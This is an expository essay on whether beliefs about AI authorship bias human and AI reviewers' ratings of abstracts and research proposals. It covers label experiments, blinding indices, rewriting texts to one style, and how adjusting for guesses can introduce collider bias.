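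Readers don't always rate a text lower when they believe AI wrote it. In *LLM or Human?*, readers who had to guess the source rated abstracts they believed to be AI-generated slightly higher for trust and clarity than those they believed to be human-written, and lower for engagement and conciseness. Akpinar and colleagues describe a clear preference for abstracts that readers took for human, but they base this mainly on which averages were significantly above the neutral point, which doesn't test whether the averages differ from each other. The readers also called only 10 of 98 abstracts fully AI-generated, so the averages for that group are very uncertain. *Do teachers spot AI?* (2024), which tested 89 novice and 200 experienced teachers on student essays, also reports mixed effects of the assumed source on quality ratings.

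### What happens when researchers supply the label

Researchers have to control what readers believe about a text's author to find out whether that belief changes their ratings. In a label experiment, they show the same text to different readers and randomly choose what to tell each reader about its author. Because the text is identical, any difference in ratings beyond chance comes from the label.

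Most such experiments use news, essays or advertisements. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) summarises several. Readers rated a news article slightly lower when Cheong and colleagues added a line saying that AI tools had helped create it. Li and colleagues found that readers discounted AI-generated writing more than AI-edited writing. Altay and Gilardi found that the label "AI-generated" does harm mainly when readers take it to mean full automation. These results suggest that the penalty, even when fairly small, depends on how much work readers think a person did.

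Accounts conflict on what Fiedler and Döpke tested in their experiment on German theses, which would be the obvious one to cite for academic prose. According to Hazra and colleagues, evaluators favoured texts labelled as human-written even when the label was wrong. Akpinar and colleagues cite the same work as a detection study, in which experts and software did only slightly better than chance. A single study could have tested both, but using it as evidence about labels would first require checking how the researchers assigned them.

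Akpinar and colleagues ran a clearer experiment. They recruited 69 people who knew machine learning, about 80% of whom had a doctorate or were studying for one. They took the abstracts of 150 machine-learning papers and used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to produce two more versions of each, one generated from the text of the paper and one edited from the human abstract.

Each reader rated three abstracts from different papers, one of each version. For each abstract, they rated their agreement with 18 statements, such as "The abstract is trustworthy", from −2 to +2. Akpinar and colleagues combined the answers into measures of trust, clarity, comprehensiveness, engagement and conciseness. They told a randomly chosen group of readers the true source of each abstract and asked the others to guess it. Those who guessed chose between the three versions and were right 35 times out of 98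 (36%), compared with the 33% expected by chance.

The table shows the average trust in each version. The last column gives the average gain from disclosure over all five measures.

| Version | Trust, source hidden | Trust, source disclosed | Gain in trust | Average gain, five measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
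| AI-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.39 |

Disclosure raised the average scores of all three versions on all five measures. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that openness about AI use increases trust even in fully AI-generated abstracts, but trust in those abstracts rose by only 0.03 points on a scale four points wide. The average passed the threshold for significantly above neutral, but it had been almost as high without disclosure. The gains for the other two versions are large enough to take seriously, though the reported significance tests again compare each average with neutral instead of comparing readers who knew the source with those who didn't.

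The readers then saw all three versions of each abstract together and chose the one they preferred. Of those who knew the sources, 55% chose the AI-edited version. The overall figure was 45%, which implies that only about a third of the readers without labels chose it, the same as picking at random. The difference of about 20 points is roughly three standard errors if the choices are independent, so it's unlikely to be chance. The labels apparently made the AI-edited version more attractive.

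These readers may have been unusually comfortable with AI. All had used language models, and 71% said they understood the models well or in depth. Akpinar and colleagues sorted the readers into three groups based on their answers to questions about AI, and only the smallest group, 26% of the readers, was sceptical. Surgeons or neurologists who rarely use language models might react differently to the same labels.

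Hazra and colleagues also tested labels, but on the people who revised the abstracts. They told half of the revisers whether a person or an AI had written the abstract. Those who knew their abstract was by an AI found it slightly less readable (p = 0.06) and were slightly less confident that reviewers would accept it unrevised (p = 0.08). Both differences are consistent with a small penalty for AI authorship, but neither is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level.

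Labels also affected how much people revised. Revisers changed an average of 310 characters in a human abstract if they didn't know the source and 248 if they did. For AI abstracts, the averages were 245 and 211. Only the drop for human abstracts is statistically significant, and Hazra and colleagues infer that disclosure matters mainly for human text. But the two drops differ by only 28 characters, with a standard error of about 40, so the data don't show that disclosure affected revisions of human abstracts more than revisions of AI ones.

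Reviewers accepted 77.3% of the AI abstracts whose revisers knew the source, compared with 70.6% of those whose revisers did not. This difference could be chance (p = 0.081). Reviewers never saw source labels, so any real difference must come from the revisions and is not evidence that reviewers reward disclosure.

### Why suspicion can hurt while disclosure helps

The editors' results are compatible with those from Akpinar's readers because the comparisons differ. The first comparison is between the editors' ratings of texts they thought were AI-written and their ratings of texts they thought were human-written. Akpinar and colleagues compared readers who knew the source with readers who were unsure.

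Not knowing whether AI wrote a text may itself lower ratings. The readers without labels had to judge how likely it was that a model had been involved, which put them on the lookout for AI. They were moderately suspicious of all three versions, with averages between 1.3 and 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 4. Akpinar and colleagues write that suspicion was above the midpoint, but these averages are below it. Readers without labels also wrote more about whether a text sounded human, while those who knew the source paid more attention to evidence and results.

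A simple model can combine this doubt with a penalty for AI. Suppose a reader gives an abstract a rating of q if they know that a person wrote it. Not knowing the source costs s points, and knowing that an AI generated the abstract costs p points:

rating with the source hidden = q − s

rating with the label "human-written" = q

rating with the label "AI-generated" = q − p

Disclosure then raises the rating of a human abstract by s and that of an AI-generated abstract by s − p. For trust, the gains were 0.40 and 0.03, so s is 0.40 and p is 0.37. The label "AI-generated" lowers trust by 0.37 points compared with the label "human-written", but disclosure also removes the reader's doubt, which raises trust by 0.40 points. By the same calculation, the label "AI-edited" raises trust by 0.15 points compared with "human-written". These estimates are rough because the groups were small and the calculation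 assumes that doubt lowers trust equally for all three versions.

The AI-generated abstracts had the highest average trust of the three versions without labels and the lowest with labels, even though their average rose slightly. Disclosing AI use might therefore not hurt an author whose paper only has to reach a fixed standard, but an author competing for a prize or a place in a journal could lose to someone whose paper gained more from being labelled human. The *Stroke* reviewers and the radiology editors had to choose among competing submissions.

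Readers may also react differently when authors disclose AI use than when they seem to hide it. A reviewer who suspects undeclared AI use is partly doubting the authors' honesty, which is why Wolkovich took her reviewer's remark about ChatGPT as an accusation of fraud. In Akpinar's experiment, the researchers supplied the labels, so nobody could suspect an author of hiding anything.

Disclosing AI use can lower people's opinion of an author. Akpinar and colleagues cite 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organisations that disclosed AI use were trusted less. They also cite a study by Rae in which an AI label did not change readers' trust in the quality of a text, but made its creator seem less qualified and less hard-working. Editors who choose a prize-winning author are judging the person more than reviewers who score an abstract are, so they may penalise AI use that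 they would overlook when judging only the text.

### Scores in real peer review

Human reviewers give lower scores to conference papers with signs of AI writing. Sharma and colleagues applied Liang's word-frequency method to papers submitted to ICLR in 2024 and 2025, and counted a paper as AI-assisted if models appeared to have written more than 15% of its text. In reviews without signs of AI use, these papers averaged 4.15 out of 10, compared with 5.12 for other papers.

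The gap of almost one point doesn't show that reviewers penalised AI use. Inexperienced authors, for example, may write weaker papers and also rely more on AI, which would produce a gap even if no reviewer had noticed the AI text. Sharma and colleagues had no information on what the reviewers believed.

On a scale from 1 to 4, reviewers scored AI-assisted papers 0.31 points lower for presentation, 0.31 lower for contribution and 0.36 lower for soundness. If the prose had put them off, the gap would probably be largest for presentation. The pattern fits weaker research better than a dislike of AI prose, although a suspicious reviewer might lower every score.

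To compare papers of similar quality, Sharma and colleagues set aside one human review of each paper and used its score as a measure of quality. Among papers with a set-aside score of 3 or less, the other human reviewers rated AI-assisted papers about one point lower than the rest. Among papers with a set-aside score of 8 or more, the gap was close to zero. Sharma and colleagues conclude that human reviewers penalise AI use in weak papers but not in strong ones.

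A single review measures quality too imprecisely to support this conclusion. Suppose reviewers have no bias at all, and AI-assisted papers are simply weaker by 0.97 points on average. If two reviews of the same paper have a correlation of r, then papers with the same set-aside score should still differ in their other reviews by about:

(1 − r) × 0.97

If the correlation were 0.4, for example, a gap of about 0.6 points, more than half of the original difference, would remain after the adjustment and look like prejudice. This can't explain why the gap disappears among strong papers, but the estimate for that group is uncertain because it included only 29 AI-assisted papers.

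The gap also disappears among accepted papers, where human reviewers gave an average of 6.48 to AI-assisted papers and 6.47 to the others. These averages don't rule out bias, because conferences accept papers largely on the basis of their scores. If prejudice lowered the scores of AI-assisted papers by a point, only those good enough to make up the point would be accepted, and their scores would look much like those of other accepted papers.

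This question will matter more as conferences require authors to declare their AI use, as ICLR does for every submission to its 2027 conference. As of November 2026, Leysen and colleagues knew of no study that had tested whether such a statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating. They tested six AI reviewers on 150 real submissions, changing only the statement, and found no significant effect when it declared AI help with writing, code or research. All six gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done all the work, and three gave significantly lower ratings when it said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments under the authors' review.

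## How much can failed blinding distort a comparison of AI and human research?

Reviewers' beliefs about authorship distort a comparison only if reviewers suspect AI more often in one group of texts than in the other. The size of the distortion therefore depends on both how well reviewers tell the texts apart and how much they dislike AI.

Suppose that believing "AI wrote this" changes a reader's rating by b points, so b is negative if readers penalise AI. Let Q be the average rating a group of texts would get if readers took all of them for human work. Then:

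average for AI work = Q(AI) + b × hit rate

average for human work = Q(human) + b × false-alarm rate

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

measured gap = true gap + b × (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose b is −0.5 on a five-point scale, slightly more than labels seemed to reduce machine-learning researchers' trust in AI-generated abstracts. If reviewers catch 70% of the AI texts and wrongly flag 20% of the human ones, the gap shifts by −0.5 × (0.7 − 0.2), or −0.25 points. AI work that is 0.25 points better would then look equal. With the urologists' rates of 49.3% and 37.6%, the shift is only about −0.06. Recruiting more reviewers reduces random error but doesn't change this shift.

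If b is positive, failed blinding raises the AI work's scores relative to the human work's. This may have happened with the AI reviewers in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 identified the source of all 32 proposals, so the full value of b would be included in the gap between their AI and human scores. They rated the AI proposals about 0.9 points higher than the human ones, while the human reviewers rated the two groups equally. A b of +0.9 would produce that gap even if the proposals were equally good, but the models may instead like the style of the AI proposals, regardless of who they think wrote them.

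The formula assumes that b is the same for both kinds of text, which may be wrong. A reader who is certain that AI wrote a text presumably deducts more than one who only suspects it, and readers may be certain more often when they are right. Suppose readers label half of the texts in each group as AI, but deduct 0.6 points from the AI texts they label this way and 0.2 from the human ones. The formula predicts no shift, but the actual shift is −0.3 + 0.1, or −0.2 points.

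### The bias in real comparisons

Reviewers recognised most of the AI work in a recent comparison of research ideas. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave 11 experienced reviewers 96 proposals by six language models and 96 real papers from 2026. For each, the reviewers saw a title, an abstract and a summary that a language model had extracted from the abstract. They labelled 86.5% of the AI proposals and 39.1% of the real papers as AI-generated.

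The table applies a b of −0.5 to this and other panels.

| AI texts compared with human ones | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Difference | Shift if b = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's medical abstracts | 68% | 14% | 54 points | −0.27 |
| Physics proposals | 79% | 28% | 51 points | −0.26 |
| *IdeaTaste* proposals | 86.5% | 39.1% | 47 points | −0.24 |
| Urology abstracts, GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 37.6% | 19 points | −0.10 |
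| Urology abstracts, all models | 49.3% | 37.6% | 12 points | −0.06 |
| Urology abstracts, Claude | 40.0% | 37.6% | 2 points | −0.01 |

The bias could be large enough to matter for *IdeaTaste*. Zhong and colleagues converted all ratings to a scale from 0 to 100, on which the AI proposals scored 11 points lower overall, 20 lower for expected success and 4 lower for presentation. Half a point on a five-point scale is an eighth of its range, or 12.5 points out of 100. A penalty of that size would shift each gap by about 6 points, which is about half of the overall gap, more than all of the presentation gap and less than a third of the expected-success gap.

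Another possible cause of that last gap is that abstracts of finished papers usually report results, which proposals can't do. Reviewers may have expected the papers to succeed because they had read about successful results, and those results would also help them guess the source.

Readers' belief that an abstract was AI-written is a poor explanation for GPT-5.5's lower ratings in the urology study. Its abstracts averaged 3.21 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.52 for the human ones. Hack and colleagues suggest that readers may judge quality differently once they suspect AI. But for this to explain the whole 0.31-point gap, b would have to be −0.31/0.192, or about −1.6 points on a scale that spans only four.

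### Blinding indices

Medical researchers have a similar problem when patients in a drug trial work out whether they got the drug or a placebo. Some researchers therefore ask patients which they think they received, and summarise the answers in a blinding index. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) compares the three available versions.

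The oldest is the James index, from 1996. Let D be the share of "don't know" answers, O the share of definite guesses that are wrong, and E the share that would be wrong if guesses had nothing to do with the true group. For two groups, with the usual weights:

James index = [1 + D + (1 − D) × (O − E)/E] / 2

The index is 0 if everyone guesses correctly, 0.5 if everyone guesses at random, and 1 if everyone answers "don't know". In the urology study, D was 2.9%, O was 47.4% and E was 51.8%, which gives an index of 0.47, close to the value for random guessing.

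"Don't know" answers can make the James index misleading. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (Petroff, Bacak and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 15% of each group guess correctly and the rest answer "don't know". The index is a reassuring 0.85, although everyone who guessed was right. How often people answer "don't know" also depends on who asks. In a heart trial that some of the same researchers were running, 29% of patients gave that answer at one site and 72% at another.

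The Bang index, from 2004, gives each group its own value:

Bang's index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / all judgments

It runs from −1, if everyone is wrong, to 1, if everyone is right. Zero means that right and wrong guesses balance. Researchers often treat values beyond 0.2 in either direction as a warning, though this threshold is only a convention. For the urology abstracts, the index comes out as follows:

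| Abstracts by | Right | Wrong | Unsure | Bang's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 73 | 44 | 3 | 0.24 |
| All three models | 172 | 177 | 11 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46 | 69 | 5 | −0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67 | 51 | 2 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59 | 57 | 4 | 0.02 |

The urologists answered "human" about equally often for Claude's abstracts and for human ones, so the blinding was close to perfect for a comparison of Claude with human authors. Their habit of answering "human" accounts for most of the 0.24 for human abstracts, which is above the threshold and would on its own suggest that they recognised human writing. The −0.19 for Claude means that they mistook its abstracts for human more often than not. The −0.01 for the AI abstracts suggests that they couldn't recognise AI writing at all.

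The two groups' values therefore have to be read together. If nobody answers "unsure", Bang's index is 2 × hit rate − 1 for the AI texts and 1 − 2 × false-alarm rate for the human ones. Adding them gives:

sum of the two indices = 2 × (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

Half the sum is therefore the factor that multiplies b in the bias formula. For the urology study, this factor is about 0.11, slightly below the 0.117 calculated from the two rates, because of the unsure answers.

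Petroff and colleagues propose using that factor directly as an index. It is the share of one group who guess "treatment" minus the share of the other group who do. For AI texts, this is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. They argue that blinding has worked if both groups hold the same beliefs, even if 90% of the patients in each think they got the drug.

Muñoz Laguna and colleagues note that no guidance yet exists on how large a value of this newer index is too large. In one of their examples, a trial in which cardiologists reviewed heart-ultrasound assessments by an AI or a sonographer, the index is 0.14. Under the bias formula, this means that about 14% of any belief effect would end up in the comparison among cardiologists who gave a definite guess. If the many who answered "don't know" had no belief to act on, the overall figure would be about 8%.

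A simulation supports the formula. Bang (2016), in *Random guess and wishful thinking are the best blinding scenarios*, simulated patients who reported outcomes 0.2 points too high on average if they thought they had the treatment and 0.2 too low if they thought they had the control. The treatment had no effect. When 60% of each group guessed correctly, 20% guessed wrongly and 20% didn't know, the trial showed a false benefit of 0.16 points. The formula gives the same result, since b is 0.4 (the gap between +0.2 and −0.2) and the rates of believing they had the treatment also differ by 0.4 (60% versus 20%). When 60% of both groups thought they had the treatment, the bias disappeared. A bias of 0.02 to 0.07 points could still appear when the treatment worked and the effect of belief grew with the outcome, because b then differed between the groups.

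The standard objection to all blinding indices is that guesses may reflect how well the treatment works. A patient who recovers may conclude that the pill was real, even if nobody revealed which pill it was. Likewise, if readers guess that weak texts are AI-written and the AI texts are weaker, the index rises even if readers noticed only quality.

Petroff and colleagues would ask patients which treatment they think they received early, before it has had time to work. Reviewers can't be asked that early, because they learn about quality and authorship from the same pages. But the *IdeaTaste* results show that reviewers don't always recognize AI work by its quality. Llama 4 Scout's proposals had by far the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100, so reviewers should have labelled them AI most often if low quality had made them suspicious. They labelled 81% of them AI, compared with 87.5% of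 DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals, which scored 46.9, close to the papers' 49.5.

### Rewriting every text in one style

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) is the best-known attempt to prevent unblinding. It compared 49 ideas by language-processing researchers with 49 by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and with another 49 AI ideas that one of the researchers had selected by hand. All the writers followed the same template, with sections for the problem, method, experiments and fallback plan. A language model then rewrote every idea in one style.

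The rewriting prompt allowed changes only to wording and formatting, with a few exceptions. For example, the rewriting model replaced informal phrases, removed numbered citations and updated any mention of an older Claude or LLaMA model to the latest version. Updating the model names removes a clue to the idea's age but also slightly changes the proposed experiment. The first author then checked every human idea by hand to make sure its content had not changed.

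In a small test, expert judges correctly identified whether rewritten ideas came from humans or AI 50% of the time. With equal numbers of each, the share of AI ideas labeled as AI minus the share of human ideas labeled as AI equals 2 × accuracy − 1. At 50% accuracy this difference is zero, which implies no bias. But a small test can't measure the difference precisely. With 50 judgments, for instance, its 95% interval would run from −0.28 to 0.28.

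The AI ideas were also longer, averaging 1,186 words versus 902. If the rewriting preserved those lengths, a reader who knew about the difference could have correctly identified an idea's source about 72% of the time by length alone. The judges apparently didn't know about the difference or didn't use it, but the 79 reviewers in the main study might have used it. Their review form never asked who wrote an idea, which avoided making them suspicious but also left no way to calculate a blinding index for their 298 reviews.

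Failed blinding is unlikely to explain the main result. Reviewers gave the AI ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ones 4.84. A prejudice against AI would have made that lead smaller, so only a preference for AI could have caused it. Even with a difference of 0.28 between the rates, b would have to be almost +3 points to produce the whole 0.80-point lead.

Reviewers recognised AI writing more often in later studies, which standardised the text less. The physicists used a shared one-page template but otherwise only corrected the language of the human proposals. In *IdeaTaste*, a model summarised every document in the same format, but reviewers also saw the original abstracts.

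Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, avoided rewriting. They randomly assigned 43 of the earlier ideas to researchers, who carried out each project and wrote a short paper about it. The same kind of author wrote up both the AI and the human ideas, so reviewers could no longer tell an idea's source from the prose, although they might still tell it from the idea itself. The AI ideas' average overall score fell from 5.38 before the experiments to 3.41 after them, while the human ideas' average fell from 4.60 to 3.97. Each project took about 100 hours, so at $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, the researchers' pay alone comes to roughly $114,000.

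Rewriting by a model is far cheaper but can damage the content. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that models can change the meaning of human essays considerably when asked to edit them. The damage will probably be mostly to the human-written texts, because a model has less to change in a text that another model wrote. Checking by hand can prevent this, but someone who knows the field has to compare every original with its rewrite.

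Rewriting every text in one style may also erase differences that the study should measure. Si and colleagues wanted to compare ideas, so differences in prose quality were a nuisance, but in a study of papers or grant proposals, clarity is usually part of the work being judged. In the physics study, the human reviewers scored DeepSeek's proposals 0.22 points above the human ones overall. DeepSeek's proposals led by 0.47 points on clarity and structure and by 0.46 on resource planning, but were level on methods and feasibility. Rewriting all the proposals in one style might have removed much of the lead in clarity, and with it the evidence that DeepSeek explained its plans better.

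### Three other remedies

Researchers can have the same model edit both groups lightly instead of rewriting them. This can limit the distortion even if the texts look AI-written. If reviewers call 90% of the AI texts and 85% of the edited human texts AI, the difference is only 5 percentage points, and a b of −0.5 shifts the gap by 0.025. The researchers could also truthfully tell reviewers that a model had edited every text. But light editing doesn't change the structure of the argument, which the student who judged linguistics introductions claimed to rely on. It also leaves the study without any purely human writing, so the study compares AI work with AI-assisted human work. That comparison may be more useful now that most biomedical papers show signs of AI help.

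Asking reviewers to guess authorship after they rate the texts takes little extra effort. The urologists and the physicists both had to say who wrote each text before rating it, so they had authorship in mind as they rated. The *IdeaTaste* form put the question last, but each reviewer filled it in for at least 32 documents and would have expected the question from the second one onwards. It is safer to collect all the ratings first and then ask about authorship without warning, though reviewers may by then need to reread the texts. Late guesses are also more open to the standard objection that a reviewer who has just given a text a low score may explain the score by guessing AI.

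These studies tested the effect of order only with AI reviewers. When a version of ChatGPT rated all the physics proposals first, it still scored the AI proposals a full point higher. Human reviewers might behave differently.

The most thorough remedy is a label experiment in which a random half of each group carries the label "AI" and the other half the label "human", whoever wrote the text. If readers believe the labels, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are both 50%, and their difference is zero by design. The experiment also measures b, as in this invented example:

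| | Labelled "human" | Labelled "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| AI text | 3.8 | 3.3 |

In each row of the table, the label "AI" lowers the score by half a point, and the AI texts score 0.2 points higher than the human texts under either label. The table would also show if the label lowered scores more for one kind of text than for the other, so researchers wouldn't have to assume a single b.

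Random labels are false half the time, so researchers need ethical approval and must tell participants the truth afterwards. A journal or conference could hardly do this with real submissions. Some readers will also distrust the labels and go by their own impressions. If a fifth of readers do so, with rates of 70% and 20% and a b of −0.5, a fifth of the original bias returns, or 0.05 points.

### Why adjusting for guesses can make things worse

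Statistically correcting for readers' guesses can create a difference between AI and human texts where none exists, if those guesses depend partly on quality. A researcher might attempt this correction by comparing AI and human texts only among those that readers called AI, and again among those they called human, to hold belief about authorship constant.

Suppose readers score 100 human texts and 100 AI texts. In each group, half the texts are weak and deserve 2 points, half are strong and deserve 4, and readers score them all fairly. Readers then guess which texts are AI-written, and they are more likely to call a text AI if it is AI-written or if it is weak. They call 10% of the strong human texts AI, 50% of the weak human texts, 50% of the strong AI texts and 90% of the weak AI texts.

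| | Human texts: number and average | AI texts: number and average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called AI | 30, average 2.33 | 70, average 2.71 | +0.38 |
| Called human | 70, average 3.29 | 30, average 3.67 | +0.38 |
| All texts | 100, average 3.00 | 100, average 3.00 | 0 |

The two groups are equally good, as the unadjusted comparison shows. After adjusting for readers' guesses, the AI texts seem better by 0.38 points. Human texts that readers call AI are probably weak, since their authorship gave readers little reason to suspect them, while AI texts that pass for human are probably strong. Comparing texts that received the same guess therefore matches weaker human texts with stronger AI texts. Statisticians call this collider bias because authorship and quality both affect the guess.

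Bang also advises caution about statistical corrections, because they rest on assumptions that researchers can seldom check, and recommends testing the blinding in a pilot study instead. The small test by Si and colleagues served that purpose.

Researchers can still use the reviewers' guesses without sorting texts by them. They can calculate the overall hit rate and false-alarm rate, take a range of plausible values for b from label experiments, and report how much the gap in scores could change. In the physics study, the human reviewers gave the AI proposals 3.51 points and the human ones 3.52. If b could be anything from −0.5 to +0.5, the true gap lies between about 0.25 points in favour of the AI proposals and 0.27 in favour of the human ones. The small number of proposals and reviewers adds further uncertainty.
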